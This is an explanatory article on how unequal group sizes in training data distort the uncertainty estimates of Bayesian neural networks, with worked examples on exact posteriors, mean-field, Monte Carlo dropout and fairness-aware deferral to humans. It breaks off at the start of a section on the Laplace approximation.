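# How unequal groups in training data distort the uncertainty estimates of Bayesian neural networks, and what this does to fairness and deferral

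## Bayesian neural networks, unequal groups and deferral: the basic ideas

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, instead of a single value for each. An ordinary network trained to recognise a disease gives one probability per patient, while a Bayesian network can give many, because each set of weights sampled from the distribution produces its own prediction. The spread of those predictions is an estimate of the network's uncertainty.

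People mostly want that estimate so they can act on it. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) suggests passing high-uncertainty inputs to a human, for example in a post office sorting letters by zip code or in a nuclear power plant. This is harder in hospitals and courts, where the inputs are people and training data usually cover some groups much better than others. If the estimate is too high or too low for one group, that changes who gets a human decision.

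### From prior to prediction

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, p(w), a distribution over the weights w before any data come in. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the outcomes in the training data D. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior, the distribution over weights after the training data have had their say:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

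The logarithm of the likelihood is a sum with one term per training example, so a group with 9,000 examples contributes 9,000 terms and a group with 1,000 contributes 1,000. The prior is often simple. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) point out in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* that finding the single most probable weights under a Gaussian prior amounts to weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The choice of prior still affects the answer, and Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call it under-examined in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

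To predict the outcome y for a new person with features x, the Bayesian recipe averages over all possible weights, each counted by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In practice, one draws a few dozen sets of weights from the posterior, runs the person's features through the network with each set, and averages the predictions. With unlimited data, the posterior would shrink to a point and every sampled network would give the same prediction.

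Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of practical size, because the network has too many weights and its formula is hard to integrate. Researchers instead use a tractable approximate posterior, and four kinds recur in the literature.

Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, usually an independent Gaussian for every weight, and searches for the member closest to the true posterior. The version by Blundell and colleagues learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters.

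Monte Carlo dropout builds on dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network. Gal and Ghahramani also used dropout at prediction time, ran each input through the network many times and showed that the collected outputs approximate a Bayesian prediction.

The Laplace approximation trains an ordinary network to its most probable weights, then fits a Gaussian around that point, using the curvature of the loss to set the width. Practitioners often apply it to the last layer only, which ignores uncertainty about the features the earlier layers compute.

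A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, commonly five, each trained from a different random starting point. It began as a non-Bayesian method, but researchers later interpreted its members as samples from separate peaks of the posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as the de facto gold standard.

The first three stay near a single peak of the posterior and so tend to report too little uncertainty. Evidential networks are related methods that need no sampling. A single pass through the network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities, and its concentration indicates the uncertainty. This takes little computation, but Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found in *probly* that both evidential methods they tried did worse than a single ordinary network at picking out the images on which to abstain.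 Their benchmark used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

A network that gives a patient a 50% chance of disease may be uncertain for two reasons. Half of the patients with these features may actually have the disease. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the outcome and remains however much data of the same kind is collected. The network may also have seen so few such patients that its sampled versions disagree about them. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce.

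Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out two ways of separating them for Bayesian networks, by variance and by entropy. For a yes-or-no outcome, write p₁, p₂ and so on for the sampled probabilities and p̄ for their mean. The variance version follows from the law of total variance:

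p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₛ(1 − pₛ) + variance of the pₛ

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, and the second is the epistemic part. With more than two classes, the same formula can be applied to each class separately. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) does this by treating each class probability as the chance of a yes.

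The entropy version replaces p(1 − p) with Shannon entropy, H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero for a certain outcome and largest, at ln 2 or about 0.693 nats, for an even chance:

H(p̄) = average of H(pₛ) + mutual information

Here the mutual information is the epistemic part of the uncertainty, or how much learning the true weights would tell us about the outcome. We can compute it with plain averages over the samples, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) explains for a finite set of distributions. Mutual information is the usual single score for epistemic uncertainty. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, start from it but object that it doesn't show which class the uncertainty is about.

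Three sampled networks might predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for one patient, and all predict 0.5 for another. Both patients then have the same averaged prediction, 0.5.

| Sampled probabilities | Measure | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | Variance | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | Entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.565 | 0.128 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
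| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

These patients have the same total uncertainty but differ in the epistemic part. That part is fairly small even for the first patient, for whom one network gives disease a low probability and another gives it a high one. It makes up about a quarter of the total by variance and under a fifth by entropy (0.13 nats, rounded). The variance of 0.06 is the sum of squared deviations divided by the number of samples, three. Toure and Stephens divide by one less than the number of samples, which would give 0.09 here, though the difference hardly matters with the 30 samples they use.

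Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either, depending on the model and the features it is given. Suppose a blood test would settle the diagnosis for one group of patients, but the data set leaves it out. The network will treat the resulting uncertainty as aleatoric. Adding the test results to the data would reduce this uncertainty, but adding more patients without them would not.

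Epistemic uncertainty can depend on how hard the outcomes are to learn as well as on how little data there is. For one toy problem, Depeweg and colleagues drew 750 points in three clusters, with noise that varied from place to place. Epistemic uncertainty rose where points were scarce, but total uncertainty did not identify those regions. In another problem, a simulated control task called wet-chicken, data were scarcest in one corner, but epistemic uncertainty peaked in a different one. An agent that overshot the edge there landed back at the opposite side, so the behaviour was harder to learn and needed more data. Similarly, a small group whose outcomes follow a simple pattern may need fewer examples than a large group whose outcomes do not.

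### Rare classes and small groups

Class imbalance means that some outcomes are much rarer than others in the training data. Group imbalance means that some demographic or other groups supply far fewer examples than others. The two are easy to run together. Here is an invented training set of 10,000 people:

| | Positive (has the disease) | Negative | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
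| Group B | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| All | 290 | 9,710 | 10,000 |

Positives make up 2.9% of the data, which is class imbalance, and group B makes up 10%, which is group imbalance. B is called under-represented because its share of the training data is small, whatever its share of the population. But the smallest combination of group and label is positives in group A. A network has 90 examples from which to learn what the disease looks like in A, and 200 for B. Doubling group B would not add to those 90 examples, and counting people by group would not reveal the shortage.

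Cells in real data can be much smaller. The COMPAS data set, which fairness researchers often use, records American criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. In *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026) used data on 5,855 of these defendants and found that the smallest combinations of race and sex held two people.

### What counts as equal treatment

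Group fairness measures require a chosen performance measure, computed separately for each group, to be equal across groups. *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure* (Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues, 2023) gives this general form. Equal accuracy requires the model to be right equally often in each group. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the model flags as positive, and the false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it misses. Equal opportunity requires equal false negative rates across groups, while equalised odds requires both rates to match. Statistical parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group, regardless of the true labels.

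These tests can give very different results when the outcome is more common in one group than in the other. In the invented data above, a perfect predictor would flag 1% of group A and 20% of group B, so it passes every test except statistical parity. A useless model that never flags anyone satisfies both statistical parity and equalised odds, since it misses all the positives in both groups. Its accuracy is 99% for A and 80% for B.

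Measurements of such a gap are themselves uncertain, and this uncertainty is separate from uncertainty about any one person. If a test set contains 20 positive members of a group and the model misses 5, the measured false negative rate is 25%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A larger test set would give a more precise estimate of the rate without changing any prediction. Conversely, a network can be very unsure about an individual even when an auditor knows its average error rate precisely. Panero and colleagues study the auditor's problem and argue that uncertainty in the fairness measure, rather than in the predictions, gauges the risk of deploying an unfair model. Deciding whose case goes to a human depends instead on the uncertainty in each person's prediction.

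### Passing cases on

Deferral means passing a case to a human or another decision maker instead of letting the model decide it. Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides itself, so a system that defers 20% of its cases has 80% coverage. (In conformal prediction, which outputs sets of possible answers, coverage means how often the set contains the true answer.) The usual test of an uncertainty score ranks the cases by that score, removes the most uncertain and measures the model's accuracy on the rest, for every possible rejection rate. When Hofman and colleagues ran this test on ImageNet, ranking by total uncertainty, a few methods beat a single ordinary network, but the ordinary network was highly competitive. So a Bayesian treatment does not guarantee better deferral, even when differences between groups are ignored.

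Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, brought deferral and group fairness together, and an appendix to their paper describes the Bayesian case. They learn a distribution over the weights by variational inference and sample J predictions for each person. The mean μ of those samples is the prediction. For the uncertainty they first compute a signal-to-noise ratio from the mean and the standard deviation σ of the samples:

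S = |μ − 0.5| / σ

The formula ρ = 1 / (1 + S) then converts S into a score between 0 and 1. If ρ exceeds a chosen threshold, the model outputs PASS and the decision maker takes the case.

Suppose the samples for one defendant are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The mean is 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.1, S is 2 and the score is 0.33. Another defendant's samples are 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. The mean is the same, but the standard deviation is three times as large and the score is 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the first case and defers the second, because it defers anyone whose mean lies within one standard deviation of 0.5. The score rises when the samples disagree more, as an epistemic measure should, but it also rises when the mean is closer to 0.5. Samples of 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 have only a fifth of the first defendant's standard deviation, yet they give the same score of 0.33 because their mean is so close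 to 0.5.

The paper's main deferral experiments use ordinary networks and simulated humans. On COMPAS, the "decision maker" was a second classifier that also saw whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently. It erred on 24% of cases, against the baseline model's 29%. Madras and colleagues wanted the model to take such differences into account. The older approach, rejection learning, gives the model a fixed penalty for every case it passes on. Their alternative, learning to defer, penalizes the model by whatever error the decision maker would make on that case. In their example, a melanoma detector is poor at spotting unpigmented tumours. Passing those cases to a doctor could make the results worse if the doctor is even less accurate on them or is biased against some of the patients.

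When a model defers cases above an uncertainty threshold, too high an uncertainty score for a group makes it defer cases it would have got right. Those people wait longer and depend on the decision maker's skill or prejudice. If the score is too low, the model keeps cases that it gets wrong, and nobody reviews them. A small group can rightly have a higher average score, since a network should be less sure when it has less data. The score is wrong when it doesn't match what the data support or how often the model errs on that group. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this because, in a population like the invented one above, nine in ten cases come from group A.

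## What exact Bayesian inference says about a small group

To judge whether a network's uncertainty about a small group is too high or too low, we need to know the correct value. We can calculate it in models with only one or two parameters, where Bayes' rule gives the posterior exactly. In these models, exact inference gives more uncertainty about the smaller group as long as each group has its own parameter. This can stop being true when the groups share a parameter or the prior links them, and a better approximation to the posterior wouldn't help.

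### One rate or two

Suppose 720 of 900 patients in group A respond to a drug, and 30 of 100 in group B. Each group has its own response rate with a uniform prior, so every rate from 0 to 1 starts equally likely. After k responses among n patients, the posterior for the rate is a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution. Its mean is m = (k + 1)/(n + 2) and its variance is m(1 − m)/(n + 3).

| Model | Data | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation |
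|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own rate | 720 of 900 | Beta(721, 181) | 0.799 | 0.013 |
| B's own rate | 30 of 100 | Beta(31, 71) | 0.304 | 0.045 |
| One rate for both | 750 of 1,000 | Beta(751, 251) | 0.750 | 0.014 |

With separate rates, the standard deviation for B is 3.4 times as large as for A, which is the behaviour we want. But by the variance formula, the epistemic part makes up only 1/(n + 3) of the total uncertainty about a group's next patient, or about 1% for B and 0.1% for A.

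The prior also matters more when there are few data. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) compare a group of three people with no positives to a group of a hundred with none. The observed rate is 0% in both, but the posterior mean is 20% for the smaller group and about 1% for the larger. Dividing people by every recorded variable at once commonly produces very small groups. In the Adult data set, a standard benchmark for predicting income, 37% of non-white people fall in groups of 25 or fewer, against 9% of white people.

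The last row of the table uses a single rate for both groups. The model gives everyone a 75% chance of responding, with a standard deviation of 0.014. B's observed rate is 30%, so the model is off by 0.45, or about 33 standard deviations. It predicts a response for every patient in B and is wrong about 70% of them. The uncertainty score of Madras and colleagues would be about 0.05 for these patients, far below the threshold of 0.5 in the earlier example, so none of them would be deferred to a human.

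An overall audit would miss this. A model that predicts 0.75 for every patient implies an expected squared error of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 per patient. If the observed rates are the true ones, the actual expected squared error is 0.1625 for A and 0.4125 for B, and weighting these 90 to 10 gives exactly 0.1875. The model therefore looks perfectly calibrated overall, although it slightly overstates its expected error on A and understates it on B by more than half.

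Running a Bayesian model comparison would reveal the mistake. With uniform priors, these data favour a model with two rates over a model with one by a factor of roughly 10²¹. The posterior for the single rate doesn't show this, because it gives only the relative probabilities of different values of that rate.

O'Neill and Costello object to pooling for a different reason. They argue that knowing only that someone comes from the combined population is less informative than knowing their group, so we should be less certain about the combined rate than about either group's. This doesn't follow, because we can know an average more precisely than its parts. Their own alternative samples the two rates and the group shares separately and then combines them, and in this example it also gives a standard deviation of 0.014. That figure fairly describes the uncertainty about the mixture, and 0.75 is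 the right prediction if the model cannot see which group a patient belongs to. These figures are misleading when the inputs reveal the group but the model cannot use that information, or when someone takes 0.014 as the uncertainty about B.

### Where the posterior ends up when the model is wrong

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. The single-rate model is misspecified for predicting responses by group, and more data of the same kind will not correct its error. With 10,000 patients in the same proportions, the standard deviation would fall to 0.004, but the error for B would still be 0.45.

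Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates near the distribution in the prior's support with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, provided that the prior puts enough probability near that distribution and the model is not too complex. This divergence measures how much log-probability a model loses, on average, compared with the true distribution.

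To see what this means for groups, write the training data as a mixture, as Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do in *Mind the GAP*. If group g has share α_g of the data, the posterior concentrates on the weights w that minimise

Σ α_g · KL_g(w)

where KL_g(w) is the model's average divergence from the truth within group g. With one response rate θ for both groups, setting the derivative to zero gives θ = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Equal shares would give 0.55. Reweighting the likelihood changes these shares on purpose.

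Real shares can be far more lopsided. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs used to train classifiers of hair colour, Rudner and colleagues give the shares as 44% non-blond women, 14% blond women, 41% non-blond men and 1% blond men. The same loss of fit per person therefore counts 44 times as much for non-blond women as for blond men. This does no lasting harm if the model can fit both groups, but if it has to trade one off against the other, it will fit blond men worse.

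Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) showed in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that the slope of the best straight-line fit to a curved relationship depends on where the inputs fall. The sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (2016), defines a regression as misspecified if its target changes with the distribution of the inputs. By this test, the single-rate model is misspecified, because its target moves from 0.75 to 0.55 when only the group shares change.

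A misspecified model's posterior can also have the wrong width. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that the posterior approaches a normal distribution with the right centre for the best-fitting parameter, but its variance need not match how much the estimate would vary from one data set to another. In the paper's example, the model assumes a noise variance of 1 when the true variance is σ². A nominal 95% interval then contains the best-fitting value only about 67% of the time if σ is 2, and almost always if σ is 0.5.

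In an ordinary regression on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, Buja and colleagues found that the usual standard error was too small by a factor of about 1.8 for the share of industrial property and too large by a factor of about 1.7 for median income. They compared it with an estimate that does not assume the model is correct. The usual formula relies on the same assumptions about noise and linearity as a simple Bayesian regression, though these analyses were not Bayesian.

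Some misspecification is fairly harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 paper shows that a Bayesian regression can recover the right curve even if it wrongly assumes normal errors. The theorems only partly cover neural networks, however. Bochkina's review (2022), *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, describes simulations in which the posterior failed to settle on the best single model because a blend of several models fitted better. This can happen when the set of models is not convex, so that a blend of two members may fall outside it. The set of neural networks of a fixed size is generally not convex. The normal approximation also assumes a single best parameter, but swapping two hidden units in a network changes its weights without changing its predictions.

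### When the class proportions change

A posterior that is accurate for the training mixture can be wrong for the people the model is later used on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak. The symptoms of sick and healthy people stay the same, but more people are sick, so someone with a given set of symptoms is now more likely to have the disease. This kind of change is called prior shift or label shift.

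Bayes' rule gives the correction, which multiplies the model's odds by the new odds of disease in the population and divides by the old odds. In the invented data set of 10,000 people from the previous section, 2.9% had the disease. If an outbreak raises this to 20%, the odds rise from 0.030 to 0.25, and the correction multiplies every patient's odds by about 8.4. A patient's predicted probability of 20% should then become 68%.

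The correction changes the uncertainty too. Suppose three sampled networks give a patient probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. After correction these become 0.48, 0.68 and 0.78, and their standard deviation grows from 0.08 to 0.12. This happens because an error keeps its size in log-odds but may grow or shrink when converted to a probability (*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, 2025). So a deferral threshold chosen on the training mixture can send different patients to a doctor after an outbreak, even though the networks have not changed.

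Applying the same correction to every group can make some predictions worse. In the invented data, 1% of group A and 20% of group B had the disease. Suppose the outbreak hits only A and raises its rate to 10%. The overall rate becomes 11%, so a single correction would multiply everyone's odds by about 4.1. The right factor for A is 11. B needs no correction, but multiplying by 4.1 would raise a B patient's predicted probability from 20% to 51%.

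The correction for prior shift assumes that the distribution of features within each class stays the same. If the outbreak involves a new strain with different symptoms, the formula no longer applies. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes prior shift from covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each outcome given the inputs does not. A change in group shares can be a covariate shift, and a model with the right probabilities for each group would need no correction for it. The correction for prior shift also needs reasonable probabilities as input, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first.

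### A prior on the difference between groups

A model with separate parameters can still tie the groups together through its prior. Let the outcome be a continuous measurement, such as a change in blood pressure, scaled so that the noise has variance 1:

y = b + d·g + noise

Here g is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, so b is A's mean (the baseline) and d is the difference between the groups. The prior on b is flat, and the prior on d is normal, centred on zero with precision λ. Precision is one over the variance, so a large λ means a strong prior belief that the groups are alike.

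The posterior precision matrix adds up what each example contributes, plus the prior. All 1,000 examples add 1 to the entry for b. The 100 examples from B also add 1 to each of the other entries:

| | b | d |
|---|---|---|
| b | 1,000 | 100 |
| d | 100 | 100 + λ |

Inverting this matrix gives the posterior covariance. Its determinant is 1,000(100 + λ) − 100², or 90,000 + 1,000λ. B's mean is b + d, and its variance is the sum of all four entries of the inverse:

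Var(b + d) = (900 + λ) / (90,000 + 1,000λ)

A flat prior has λ = 0, so the variance is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.100, which is what 100 examples should give. With λ = 1,000 and the same patients, the variance is 1,900/1,090,000 and the standard deviation falls to 0.042.

| Prior precision λ | Standard deviation, A | Standard deviation, B | Weight on B's own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 | 0.100 | 100% |
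| 100 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.042 | 17% |
| Infinite | 0.032 | 0.032 | 10% |

The last column shows the share of B's estimate that comes from B's own average; the rest comes from A's. The prior has little effect on A. With a flat prior, it would take about 574 patients to reach B's standard deviation of 0.042, so assuming that the groups are alike reduces B's uncertainty as much as about 474 more patients would.

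If that assumption is true, 0.042 is the correct figure. If the real difference is 1, the estimate for B will be off by about 0.83 on average, or 20 times its reported standard deviation. For some differences in between, the prior improves the estimate but still makes it look too certain. With λ = 1,000, borrowing from A reduces B's mean squared error whenever the true difference is below about 0.11. At a difference of 0.1, the typical error is 0.089, slightly better than the 0.100 without borrowing, but the reported standard deviation is 0.042.

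In a neural network, weight decay can act as such a prior on whichever weights carry the difference between groups. People normally set it without considering the groups, although Rudner and colleagues design priors that favour rare groups. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that epistemic uncertainty misses the resulting bias entirely, because disagreement between sampled models can't reveal an error they all share. They trained an ensemble on artificial data with one region where the curve was hard to learn and the noise was close to zero. The networks got the curve wrong there, but their epistemic uncertainty stayed low and the error showed up as aleatoric uncertainty, so a user would wrongly conclude that more data could not help.

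They recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately on held-out data. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that we can still trust such estimates locally if the model's epistemic uncertainty is calibrated. This is reasonable where someone can check the calibration, but a small group may provide very few cases for doing so.

### When borrowing is justified

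A hierarchical model can learn λ from the data instead of fixing it in advance. It treats each group's mean as a draw from a common distribution and estimates how much these means vary. If they vary little, the model pulls the group estimates strongly towards the common mean. This is called partial pooling, and it lies between estimating each group separately and giving all groups the same estimate.

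Gelman (2004), in *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, compared all three approaches on measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 houses across 85 Minnesota counties. One county had only two measurements, and its estimate without pooling was implausibly high. When Gelman removed houses one at a time and predicted their radon levels on a log scale, the typical error was 0.86 with no pooling, 0.84 with complete pooling and 0.79 with the hierarchical model. Some of this modest gain may come from a measurement of soil uranium that only the hierarchical model used.

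If the noise has standard deviation 1, the true group means vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the common mean is well known, then the estimate for a group of n examples puts a weight of n/(n + 11.1) on the group's own average, where 11.1 is 1/0.3². That weight is 15% for a group of two, 90% for a group of 100 and 99% for a group of 900. For the group of 100, pooling lowers the posterior standard deviation of the group's mean only from 0.100 to 0.095. Partial pooling learned this way therefore helps most when data are very scarce and makes little difference to a group of 100.

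But a model needs many groups to learn how much groups vary. Gelman justifies a flat prior on the variation between counties by noting that there are many counties. Two sexes or five ethnic categories provide very little information about this variation, so the choice of prior largely determines how much the model borrows from other groups. Groups with weak data also have less influence on the common mean, even though their estimates move further towards it, as *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) points out.

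Medical regulators face the same problem when they use adult data to judge a drug for children. In its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration asks companies to justify the relevance of any information they borrow. For two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, reviewers accepted the adult data because type 2 diabetes has similar underlying causes in children, even though it progresses differently. The reviewers therefore had evidence from outside the trial that the groups were alike, but no such evidence supports a network's weight decay.

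Some hierarchical models are designed to borrow information across groups only where the data support it. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) lists one that borrows less when subgroups differ more, and another that first clusters subgroups by response and borrows only within each cluster. Both still depend on the small group's own data to detect whether it differs, and with a handful of patients a large difference can look like noise.

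The FDA also suggests repeating an analysis with a prior that carries little information, to show how much the conclusion depends on borrowing. In the blood-pressure example, this would mean reporting 0.100 alongside 0.042. Whoever decides which patients need a doctor's review could then see that most of the apparent certainty about group B came from group A.

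## How approximate posteriors misstate uncertainty about small groups

In the blood-pressure example, exact inference with a flat prior gave a standard deviation of 0.033 for group A's mean and 0.100 for group B's. A neural network has to use an approximate posterior instead, and each common approximation discards some of the information in the true posterior. This loss often matters more for a small group than for a large one, and some approximations even give lower uncertainty for the smaller group.

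### Mean-field: treating the weights as independent

Variational inference with an independent Gaussian for every weight is called mean-field, and it cannot represent correlations between weights. To see what this costs, take the same 900 patients in A and 100 in B, with flat priors and a noise variance of 1, but code the group variable s as +1 for A and −1 for B:

y = b + d·s + noise

A's mean is now b + d and B's is b − d. The posterior precision matrix is

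| | b | d |
|---|---|---|
| b | 1,000 | 800 |
| d | 800 | 1,000 |

Inverting it gives each parameter a variance of 0.00278 and a covariance of −0.00222 between them, which is a correlation of −0.8. The 900 patients in A pin down the sum b + d, so if b is too high, d is probably too low. These errors largely cancel in A's mean but add up in B's:

Var(b + d) = 0.00278 + 0.00278 − 0.00444 = 0.0011

Var(b − d) = 0.00278 + 0.00278 + 0.00444 = 0.0100

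The exact standard deviations are again 0.033 and 0.100. The mean-field approximation replaces this posterior with the closest independent Gaussians. For a parameter with diagonal precision Λ, it uses the variance v that minimises Λv − ln v, which is v = 1/Λ. This is the variance the parameter would have if all the others were known. Here the variance is 0.001 for both b and d. Because the approximation ignores their correlation, these variances add, so A and B both get a variance of 0.002, or a standard deviation of 0.045.

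The result depends on how we code the groups, although the patients and the model stay the same:

| Method and coding | Standard deviation, A | Standard deviation, B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, any coding | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| Mean-field, A = +1 and B = −1 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Mean-field, A = 0 and B = 1 | 0.032 | 0.105 |
| Mean-field, A = 1 and B = 0 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| Mean-field, A = 0.2 and B = −1.8 | 0.033 | 0.100 |

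When B is the baseline (A = 1 and B = 0), mean-field gives B a smaller standard deviation than A, about a third of the correct value for B. More data in the same proportions would shrink every standard deviation by the same factor, so their ratios wouldn't change. With the +1 and −1 coding, the mean-field standard deviations depend only on the total number of patients. If the split were 990 to 10, they would still be 0.045 for both groups, while the exact value for B would be 0.316.

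The last row centres the group variable so that it averages zero over the patients. This removes the correlation and makes mean-field exact. Practitioners often standardise their inputs, which would solve the problem in this small model. But the later layers of a network use learned features, and nobody chooses how those features code the groups. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so their outputs don't average zero unless the network normalises them. We therefore can't tell from the group sizes alone whether mean-field will overstate or understate the uncertainty about B.

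### People who fall between the clusters

Ignoring correlations between weights also understates uncertainty for people whose features lie between two well-covered groups. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a network with 50 hidden units on points from a noisy sine wave, leaving a gap between two clusters of inputs. They compared mean-field with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples from the posterior itself and serves as the reference for small networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's error bars widened in the gap, but mean-field's stayed about as narrow as they were near the data. The error bars also widened with a Gaussian approximation that included correlations between the weights, so the model could represent the uncertainty, and mean-field's independence assumption caused the narrow error bars.

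They also proved that one simple kind of network can never widen in a gap. It has a single layer of ReLU units with fixed input weights, and independent distributions over its output weights. If hᵢ(x) is the output of hidden unit i, the variance of the prediction is

Var f(x) = Σ Var(wᵢ) · hᵢ(x)² + Var(bias)

Each hᵢ(x)² is flat on one side and curves upwards on the other, so their weighted sum is convex. A convex curve never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. If age is the only input and the variance is 0.01 at both 20 and 70, the variance at 45 can be at most 0.01, even if the training data include nobody between 25 and 65. The proof doesn't cover networks with uncertain input weights, but Foong and colleagues trained one such network and its variance was also convex.

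Testing on randomly chosen data can miss this failure. Mean-field was among the best methods on standard regression benchmarks with random test sets. Foong and colleagues then sorted each data set by one input at a time and held out the middle third for testing. On two data sets, energy and naval, mean-field did about as badly as an ordinary network with no weight uncertainty, which assigned far too little probability to the test outcomes. A random test set contains few people from a small group, so a clinical model could pass its usual validation and still fail in this way for that group.

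### Monte Carlo dropout: a spread set by the dropout rate

Take a single linear unit with weight w and input x. Dropout switches it off with probability p, and otherwise multiplies its output by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average at wx. The variance of the output is

w²x²p / (1 − p)

The number of training examples does not appear in this formula. *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout* (2020) finds the same for a simple linear network, and adds that the variance grows with the square of the predicted value. A group with high blood pressure would therefore get more uncertainty than a group with low blood pressure, regardless of their sizes. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that the dropout distribution stays the same when someone duplicates the data set. An exact posterior would narrow, because the likelihood counts each copy as a new observation.

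The number of examples can still affect the standard deviation through the weight w. Suppose x is 1 for the members of one group and 0 for everyone else, the group's average outcome is 1, and p is 0.1. Training with dropout then gives w = 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.30, whether the group has 900 members or 100. If we add weight decay in the form of a 100w² penalty on the summed squared error, which corresponds to a prior with precision 100, the trained weight for a group of n people becomes n/(n/0.9 + 100).

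| Standard deviation | Group of 900 | Group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, no weight decay | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Dropout with weight decay | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Exact posterior with the same prior | 0.032 | 0.071 |

Weight decay shrinks the small group's weight towards zero more than the larger group's, which also reduces its dropout variance. The smaller group therefore gets a lower uncertainty estimate than the larger group, when it should get a higher one.

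Tuning the dropout rate can correct the overall level of uncertainty. Without weight decay, the variance in this example is p(1 − p), so a rate of about 0.0011 gives the large group its correct standard deviation of 0.033, but it gives the small group the same value. A rate of about 0.01 would be right for the small group but would make the large group's uncertainty three times too high. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) notes that the rate needs tuning for each layer, data set and amount of data, and describes Concrete Dropout, a variant that learns the rates during training. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that dropout kept mutual information within a fairly narrow range, and links this to unoptimised rates. Learned rates let the uncertainty fall as the data set grows, but all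 groups share each layer's rate, and the largest group has the most influence on it.

In a larger network, different inputs activate different units, so dropout can give different people different uncertainties, but these differences may have little to do with where the data are. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) fitted 15, 50 and 150 points with dropout, another Bayesian neural network and a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of functions that allows exact inference. The last two gave low uncertainty near the data and higher uncertainty in the gaps. Dropout gave roughly the same variance everywhere, even in a two-dimensional version where its errors in the gap were large. Combining dropout networks trained from different starting points brought the results closer to those of the other two methods.

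Poor uncertainty estimates can also create imbalance in a training set that starts out balanced. In active learning, a model selects examples for people to label next, usually those it is most uncertain about. Pop and Fulop (2018), in *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning*, started with 20 images of handwritten digits, balanced across the ten digits, and had a dropout network select 10 more at a time until it had 1,000. The resulting training set was highly imbalanced. To check whether the network had selected the harder digits, they trained another on all 60,000 images and found that its predictions for the over-represented digits were not especially uncertain. An ensemble of three dropout networks reached higher accuracy with the same number of labels.

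### Laplace: building on a solution that overfits the rare class

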